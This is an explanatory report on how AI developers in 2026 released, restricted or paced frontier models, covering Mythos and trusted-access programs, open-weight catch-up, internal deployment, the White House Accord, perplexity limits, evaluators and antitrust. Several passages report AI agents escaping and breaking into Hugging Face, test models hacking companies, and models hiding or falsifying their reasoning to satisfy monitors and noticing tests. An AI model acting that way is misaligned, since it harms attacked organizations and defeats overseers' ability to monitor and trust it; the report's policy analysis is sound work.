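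METR had more access when it examined automated research in the autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Anthropic had written in the public report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's illustration, doubled progress means a factor of 81 in a year; 1.97 would give about 76, and no measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish the two.

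Experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it hadn't crossed it in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded in November that it had. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, and hadn't taken part in the study or seen the unredacted report. When informed people can disagree in good faith, a company under pressure can easily settle on the convenient answer without lying to anyone.

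METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." A company would have a good reason to keep such details from its rivals whether it was worried about a race or simply wanted to win. METR was able to say that Anthropic had withheld evidence and describe some of it in general terms, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

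METR's agreement and objections became public about three months after the date they concern, and METR can't order Anthropic to delay anything. Evaluators working inside the company could raise a problem before a launch. That would change the outcome only if Anthropic had promised in advance to wait for their answer, even when a rival has just released a model.

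## Can useful AI reach people quickly while dangerous capabilities wait?

A company can often release some of its model's capabilities before a safety test is finished. In the opening case, the unfinished test covers breaking into computer networks, while the nurses want help with patient notes. If the company can give them that help without giving intruders a better tool, the nurses don't have to wait for the test. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to separate useful help from dangerous capabilities in 2026, with models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

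### Ways to release part of a model's abilities

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group, watches for faults, fixes them, and lets in a larger group only if the results are good enough. This protects most people from faults that appear in ordinary use, but later groups have to wait. Small groups also miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and the developer needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance. Staged release is even worse at revealing deliberate misuse, because a criminal who can't get in early will wait for the general release.

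A limited release can keep such people out for longer. The developer checks who applicants are and what they want to do, lifts some safeguards for those it accepts, monitors their use, and closes the accounts of anyone who abuses the model. Everyone else gets a weaker model or nothing, and small organizations with no security team will find it hardest to qualify. Vetting can also fail: Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* links to a news item about unauthorized users who got into Mythos despite Anthropic's controls.

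Developers can also open a model to everyone and block certain requests. If a classifier detects a forbidden subject in a request or an answer, the system refuses or, as with Fable 5, passes the question to a weaker model. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones, even a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a model handles a million sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. A classifier that catches nine of the ten but wrongly stops 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 harmless sessions a day.

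Most users hardly notice when dangerous capabilities are blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a set of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer blocks, scored 75.3%. But blocks can be a serious problem for people who work on the blocked subject. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) links to a Fortune report that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model to fight off OpenAI's escaped agents, because the safeguards on American models hampered its defense. Some blocks apply even to vetted users. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on December 8 that it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Cryptographers who attack codes to test their safety will have to use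 another tool.

A developer can give people the benefit of a strong model through a narrow product, where the developer controls what goes in and what comes out. In the Nairobi clinics, for example, the software took in notes from a visit and showed a colored signal. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, now runs on Mythos 5.2, so a business can benefit from the restricted model without direct access to it. An attacker might still use it to scan another company's code for flaws, but that is much less useful to them than a model that will plan and carry out the break-in. Narrow products give users less flexibility, and people whose needs the developer didn't think of get nothing.

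The remaining method is to help people use models that developers have already tested and released. This adds little new danger, though it can't help with tasks that older models do badly. It can also work quickly: Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that businesses fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general release. The developer has to spend money on training and supporting users, and may get less attention for this than for a new model.

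### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic began its limited release in April 2026 so that defenders could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens, two and a half times Fable 5's launch price, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

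By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The comparison shows how much more the restricted model found than one that anybody could buy.

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which make their code public and are often maintained by volunteers. It reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed only 75 by the time of the update. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they couldn't keep up. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some fixes, so the final share of flaws fixed should be considerably higher.

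On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people depend on them is a good way to protect those who may never use the model themselves, such as the hospital in the opening case.

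In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. Fable 5 went on general release a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also notes how quickly Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to launching a public version. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company released the model because it had become more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

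That could be true, since testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic may have been cautious in public until the tests were finished. It had also filed confidentially for its share sale just over a week before the launch, and OpenAI already had a strong rival on the market. Nobody has shown that either fact changed the launch date. But three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defended the safeguards as making Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry." Under that standard, a release is easier to justify if a competitor has already deployed a risky model.

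The strictest restriction therefore lasted nine weeks, from April 7 to June 9. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for up to 90 days so that others can fix it. For a flaw found on April 7, that period ended four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, has stayed restricted for much longer. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic did the same with version 5.2 in November. Mythos users normally have to let the company keep their data for 30 days so it can check for misuse, which some organizations with confidential records may find hard to accept.

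### OpenAI's trusted-access program

OpenAI decided to give far more people access. On April 14, 2026, a week after the Mythos announcement, it said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, a program it had started in February, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

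By May, customers could have three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with one published software flaw. An ordinary user who asks GPT-5.5 for code that exploits the flaw gets a refusal and an offer of safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. A verified defender gets the code to test whether a fix works, but no help using it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, will attack a live system if the user has permission to test it. OpenAI mainly trained this version to refuse less, and doesn't intend it to be much better at hacking than ordinary GPT-5.5.

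From June 1, individual users of the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, since anyone who stole a defender's password would otherwise get the defender's privileges.

A small water company has a better chance of getting help from OpenAI's program than from a list of 50 hand-picked partners. But checking applicants' identities doesn't reveal their intentions. If one in 1,000 approved applicants is dishonest, a program with 5,000 members has about five dishonest members. Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need the best tools, and no company could choose that many by hand. It has since moved closer to OpenAI's method by letting security teams and life scientists apply for access.

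### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to ordinary users about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted both models' gains in hacking ability among the largest it had seen. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders little time before a strong rival was on sale, though OpenAI had safeguards to block dangerous requests.

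Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar estimate with a different measure. Also in July, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so about 20 times.

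Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted June model, on three simulated networks. On one, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. That difference is too small to show which model is better, but the results do show that the gap had closed. Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused nothing. The networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. Martin reported that OpenAI's newest models were already ahead, having completed the institute's hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could.

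An ability that Anthropic had given only to vetted users therefore became available to anyone with suitable computers after about five months. The restriction was useful only if defenders fixed flaws in the meantime. If they fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, 44% are left after five months. Restricting the model for two more months would reduce that to 32%, but fixing 40% a month from the start would leave 8% after five months. A developer that wants to protect the public may achieve more by paying people to fix software than by trying to restrict its model for longer.

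### What medicine does with unproven drugs

Doctors have more experience than AI developers with giving people something promising before anyone has proved it works. In the United States, an arrangement called expanded access lets some seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug if they have no good alternative and can't join a trial. The patient's doctor applies, the manufacturer has to agree, and the FDA and an ethics board check that the possible benefit justifies the risk. The FDA allows nearly all of these requests. The manufacturer generally can't charge more than its costs.

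AI developers could copy much of this in a limited release. They could start with the people who would lose most by waiting, require reports on what happens, and charge only what the model costs to run. Charging at cost would also make it easier to believe that the developer was releasing early for the users' sake. But a dying patient agrees to the risk and is mostly the only one exposed to it. A security firm's need for a hacking tool isn't enough to justify access, because a leak could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

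Under accelerated approval, which the FDA has formally used since 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumor. The company must then run further trials to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way and that had been on the market for more than five years. Later trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43% of them. Some patients got a good drug years earlier, but others took drugs that may not have helped them.

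A developer could similarly release a model on early evidence and promise follow-up tests by a fixed date. With millions of users, the developer might have enough data within weeks, whereas cancer trials take years. But a faulty model can also reach millions of people on its first day, while drugs spread more slowly through individual prescriptions. The developer should therefore keep the first stage small even if the follow-up will be quick.

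A bad follow-up result also needs to have consequences. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found that it didn't work, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023, partly because its manufacturer fought the decision to withdraw it. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require confirmatory trials to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule by hiring an outside tester and agreeing before launch which results would make it withdraw the model. Otherwise it may find reasons to keep selling the model after a bad result, as Makena's manufacturer did with its drug.

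A developer can withdraw a model with little technical difficulty if the model runs on the developer's own computers. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, and customers could still use its older models. A hospital that relies on a new model needs a fallback like this, because a sudden withdrawal without one could endanger patients.

None of this works for downloadable weights. They are files of numbers that people can copy, share and run on private computers, where the developer can't see what they do. The classifiers that block dangerous requests normally run on the developer's computers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Developers can train a model to refuse, but people with the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI points out that downloadable weights also have advantages, including that a hospital can keep patient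 data on its own machines and that no supplier can change or remove the model it depends on. However, while a drug regulator can stop further sales of a bad medicine, nobody can stop further copying of a file that thousands of people already have.

### Keeping the strongest models inside companies

By November 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether the strongest models should ever go on general release. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release these models, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

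The case for keeping a model inside the company is strongest when nobody can trust its test results. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy monitors. If a model can mislead its testers, good results don't justify giving it to millions of people. Keeping it inside also stops criminals from trying thousands of ways around its safeguards. Under one proposal, the public would still benefit from products that companies build on the hidden models for business, science and mathematics.

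A good deal of evidence supports Anthropic's reply that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The company told Mills that its responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves." According to Gioino, its own models hacked three companies during testing, while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing." An internal model can therefore run with fewer safeguards than a public one, and with fewer people outside the company who might notice a problem.

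Keeping a model internal protects against misuse by outside users, but not against theft, misuse by staff, or the model acting on its own. A developer that keeps a model internal because it is dangerous should therefore guard it more heavily than the models it sells.

The people who bear those remaining risks may also get very little in return, while the developer's staff can use the model to build its successor. If the model makes their research 25% faster, they do 15 months' work in a year and gain three months on a rival without such a model. That is about as large a lead as any of the leading American developers usually has. A company could give up a year of sales and still benefit overall, so the lost revenue doesn't prove that it withheld the model for the public's benefit.

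Developers could help by sharing what a model produces while they hold back the model itself. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, everyone got the result, and others could check the proof by computer without using the model. Few benefits are that easy to check or share. A company could publish a new drug's design, but the drug would still need trials before patients could use it, and a teacher who wants help with tomorrow's lesson needs access to a model.

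### One medical model, four releases

Suppose a developer has a model that is excellent at diagnosis but could also guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Its safeguards on biology questions need three more months of work. The table compares four options for the developer.

| Release | Who gains | Who bears the risk | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers, including clinics with poor internet connections | The whole public, for as long as copies exist | Nothing |
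| General release with risky biology blocked | Most patients and clinicians | The public, if someone gets around the blocks | Access, within hours, but not what people have already learned |
| Diagnosis product for hospitals | Patients of the hospitals that use it | Mainly those patients, if the diagnosis is wrong | Access, if hospitals keep an older tool to fall back on |
| Internal use only | The developer, and others if it shares results | The public, if the model escapes or someone steals or misuses it | Its own use, but not a theft or an escape |

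The diagnosis product is the best place to start. It takes in symptoms and test results and returns a list of likely illnesses, so a user has little chance to ask about making a virus. Doctors who treat infections may also prefer it to the general release, which would block their questions more often than a heart specialist's because theirs look most like the forbidden ones. Those blocks would hurt clinics in poor countries most, since they tend to see more infectious disease. Vetted biologists could meanwhile use the full model under the kind of monitoring that Mythos users accept.

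Starting this way still leaves people out. Suppose the product reaches 300,000 patients a month and a general release would reach a million. Over three months, 2.1 million people go without the new model. If it saves one more life per 10,000 patients than the older tools do, the delay results in 210 preventable deaths. An attack with the virus might kill a million people, so waiting would save more lives on average if finishing the blocks lowers the chance of an attack by more than about one in 5,000. Nobody can measure a chance that small, but if testers are getting around the unfinished blocks within a day, it would be reckless to assume that finishing them would reduce the risk by less than that.

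The developer should set the standard for the blocks before the hospital product launches, so that it isn't choosing one under pressure if a rival opens its own model to everyone in the second month. Once the blocks are ready, the developer can move to a general release and withdraw it if the blocks fail. It should publish the weights only if it would accept everything people might do with an unblocked copy. A successful year of general release doesn't show what people would do with that copy, because the blocks were working throughout.

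## Can rival developers slow down together without serving themselves?

A developer that keeps its blocks in place after a rival has opened a similar model to everyone loses customers for its caution. In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers said that they should slow down together. Amodei calls this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. If every developer waited, none would lose customers for waiting. But rivals that agree to hold back can also spend less on research and keep their prices up, which would benefit them whether or not the slowdown made anyone safer.

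### The calls of September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was the first to call for a slowdown, in his September 6 essay *An Alien Mind*. According to Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, he wrote that developers couldn't keep scaling up their models "at maximum speed for much longer" with the alignment and monitoring methods they had. He wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Days earlier, OpenAI had launched its Astra model with confident claims about how well it was aligned.

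Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published later that month, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and its capabilities had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, because Amodei thought more capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions could have done catastrophic damage. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

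His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
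- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to only one of the three steps, admitting the evaluators, which it promised to do whatever its rivals did. Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Amodei endorsed the other two steps but did not commit Anthropic to slowing its training unilaterally. Other industry leaders agreed that development needed to slow down. Their public agreement was useful because a government is more likely to act when the companies ask it to, but it required very little of them.

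### What the White House Accord requires

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text is very short, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of checks:

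- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well they are aligned, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and oversees the repairs.

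The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build the next one. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely," which is nearly the opposite of a joint limit. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the Accord advocates steps similar to his own. But a company could satisfy the Accord with an auditor who visits once a year and would see much less than someone who works in the building.

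The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as finished. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Trump said that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company that ignored it would risk some embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later.

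OpenAI announced a large set of new products, including a personal assistant, on the day of the signing. This looks worse than it is, because a company can sell more products built on its existing models while slowing the training of new ones. Much of the public would probably prefer this.

### Amodei's five principles

By November, Amodei was asking for a law. In the second part of his essay, he proposes five principles for it. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, have the models tested and audited, and allow embedded evaluators. The other two principles are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pacing frontier development.

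If Congress passed only the first three, a developer would have to find out more about its models and let others check, but could still go as fast as it liked. The speed limit addresses a danger that audits alone would probably miss. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next, to three months, then six weeks, then three weeks. If this pattern continued, developers would get through every later generation within a year of starting. Shortages of chips and the time that experiments take would stop this well before then, but an evaluator who needs two months to study a model would fall behind by the third generation. A law requiring at least three months between generations would let the evaluator keep up.

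Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Both positions count in his favor, because a company that wanted rules for its own protection would ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both but adds that liability alone isn't enough. He is much less impressed by the idea that Anthropic leads a race to the top. He says Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, so it pulls its rivals along in both races, and he considers the safety standard they are moving toward "woefully inadequate."

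### A limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI's main contribution has been a way to measure where a limit should go. On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. If p1 to pN are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next, then

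log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although competitors could see from them where the company stood. GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 in 2022 and GPT-4 scored 0.91 in 2023, according to *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 0.76 and an unreleased model 0.73. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token has risen from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

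Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have reached a concrete goal, such as replacing today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. He also wants them to agree, before anyone first uses such models, on how to test them and how to look for flaws in each other's arguments that the models are safe. This is a proposal and doesn't yet bind anyone, including OpenAI.

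Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quickly pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which distorts the score. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, and the sum in the formula comes to 1,000 for both. A developer that splits the text into 1,000 tokens scores 1.00, and one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.77. Anthropic would therefore seem much nearer the limit than it is. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, provided everyone used the same text.

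Other problems are harder to fix. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check the figures, and Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity misses much of what models gain from step-by-step reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. A developer could therefore stop just short of the limit and keep making its model more capable with further training. Still, a limit on perplexity may be better than the obvious alternative, a limit on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power wouldn't catch.

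### Promises and actions by December

On November 30, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing a cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The cap would be raised as confidence in safety methods grew. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards each time their models crossed a capability threshold. 凤凰网 notes that the essay was less specific than Amodei's and didn't mention government involvement.

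Altman and Brockman also made the best argument for coordination that either company has offered. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and they said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They wrote that the company increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs held to the same standards. Heath had already reported a pause in August, so OpenAI may have paused twice, or the two accounts may describe one long pause.

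The table separates what the companies promised from what they only supported.

| | Promised | Endorsed | Done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Joint limits, a federal law, coordination with China | Evaluators working inside the company; six-week training delay |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators; voluntary standards with other developers | A cap on capabilities; international rules | Paused training, cancelled a model, published its perplexity figures |
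| All six signatories | The Accord's four layers of checks | Possible laws later | Signed the Accord |

Nearly everything in the last column is something one company did by itself. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed for going further, and predicts that OpenAI will discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

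### What an embedded evaluator can check

A joint slowdown will last only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping to it. An outsider can only take Anthropic's word that it won't start pretraining its next model until January. An embedded evaluator could check the records of the company's computing clusters, where a pretraining run would be very hard to hide because it would occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The evaluator could also look up which projects the reassigned engineers were working on, sit in on planning meetings, and ask junior staff in private whether the official account was true.

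Smaller breaches are much easier to miss. If a company runs 10,000 training jobs in a month and five break its promises, an evaluator who examines 200 jobs at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the five. Software that searches every record for suspicious patterns would do better, if the company lets the evaluator run it and doesn't control what goes into the records.

Evaluators can't see other things at all. A company could rent computing power through a partner, and an evaluator who sees only the company's own clusters wouldn't know. An evaluator at one company learns nothing about a rival that hasn't let evaluators in. And no one can observe what a company would have done without its promise, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise caused a delay or the delay would have happened anyway.

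The most worrying blind spot for evaluators is the models themselves. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, and the main methods of auditing their alignment to get worse. Even if an evaluator confirms that a company ran all the tests it promised, the results may still be misleading.

Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks. Access can achieve little without firm action, as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and concluded that its supervisors hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and hadn't acted firmly enough on the problems they did find. Evaluators whom an AI company admits voluntarily lack the legal authority those supervisors had.

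Evaluators could still be very useful as go-betweens. If the same organization worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could tell each that the other was keeping its word, without revealing how either trains its models. That would address much of OpenAI's complaint about not knowing what other labs were doing. The arrangement would have to be narrow, though, because companies that limit competition through a shared intermediary can break the law just as they can by agreeing directly.

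### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

The Sherman Act, an American antitrust law passed in 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason," weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Violators can face criminal charges, and anyone they harmed can sue for three times the damage.

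Safety is a weak defense in an antitrust suit, as the National Society of Professional Engineers discovered. Its code, which tells engineers to put public safety first, once also forbade them to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so a town that wanted a bridge couldn't compare prices. The government sued in 1972. The society argued that price competition would make engineers spend less time on their designs, and that people would get hurt.

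The Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers in 1978. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason doesn't support "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable." The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry that wanted an exception for dangerous products had to ask Congress for one. It didn't find that price competition among engineers was always safe. Developers who agreed to train more slowly wouldn't be fixing prices, so a court could distinguish the two cases. But like the engineers, they would mainly argue that competition makes them careless.

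Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because companies have used them to hurt the public. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers say their agreement would slow down a technology that endangers the public rather than one that protects it, and a court would have to work out whether that was true.

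The developers' legal risk depends mostly on what they agree to do. An agreement on how to test for help with biological weapons resembles the safety standards that many industries write together, which courts normally judge by the rule of reason. Sharing information about a new attack may not reduce competition at all. But an agreement not to train any model below a log-perplexity of 0.70 would directly limit how good their products can be. OpenAI has pledged to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support," which is safe enough for standards on testing but could be very risky for limits on capability.

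A lawsuit against four developers in September 2026 made the legal risk concrete. In a case about a joint slowdown, the plaintiff would first have to show that the companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that it isn't enough to point out that rivals behaved alike and assert that they conspired. Each company is free to slow down on its own, and two that publish similar essays on the same day may have the same worries or be watching each other closely.

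Public appeals to rivals can cause legal trouble even without an agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a conference call how it would end a price war if its only competitor did the same. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An executive who writes "we will slow down if you do" is making an uncomfortably similar offer. However, the Supreme Court ruled in a 1961 case about railroads and truckers that companies are free to campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Amodei's proposals for Congress are therefore legally much safer than a private deal with Altman would be.

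### Should developers get an exemption?

Developers have an understandable case for an antitrust exemption. If the law stops them from agreeing on limits, each must either slow down alone, as OpenAI says it did in September, or continue at a speed it considers dangerous. Antitrust law exists to protect the public, so it would be perverse if it forced companies into a race that would harm the public. Congress also moves slowly, while AI is currently advancing quickly.

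Critics reply that the request is self-serving. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." He seems to mean that no careful company would lose ground to a careless one, which is fair. But members of a cartel also give up no advantage over each other, and their customers are worse off. If two developers each spend $10 billion a year on research mainly to keep up with each other and agree to halve that spending, each saves $5 billion a year and neither loses customers to the other. Their customers get better models later, and may get no extra safety if the companies keep the savings.

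Some critics would therefore allow the talks but have a public body run them. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and protect them from antitrust claims for what they do under it. Officials must chair the drafting meetings and keep a full transcript. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the procedure in 2020 to let rival companies coordinate pandemic supplies. A similar agreement on AI could cover one narrow subject, such as a training limit, but it shouldn't cover prices or customers. It could expire after a year unless the government renewed it.

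Government involvement doesn't guarantee that outsiders are heard. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies and agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but didn't publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers complained. Their complaint was fair, because they can't prepare for rules that only their larger competitors have read.

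### Protection from cheaper models

Smaller companies and supporters of open-weight models object more broadly that safety rules would protect the leading developers from cheap competition. One reason is that fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million, they would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue from the first half of 2026, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that took in $50 million. The leaders may also gain if a rule makes free models illegal, since many of their business customers are looking for something cheaper.

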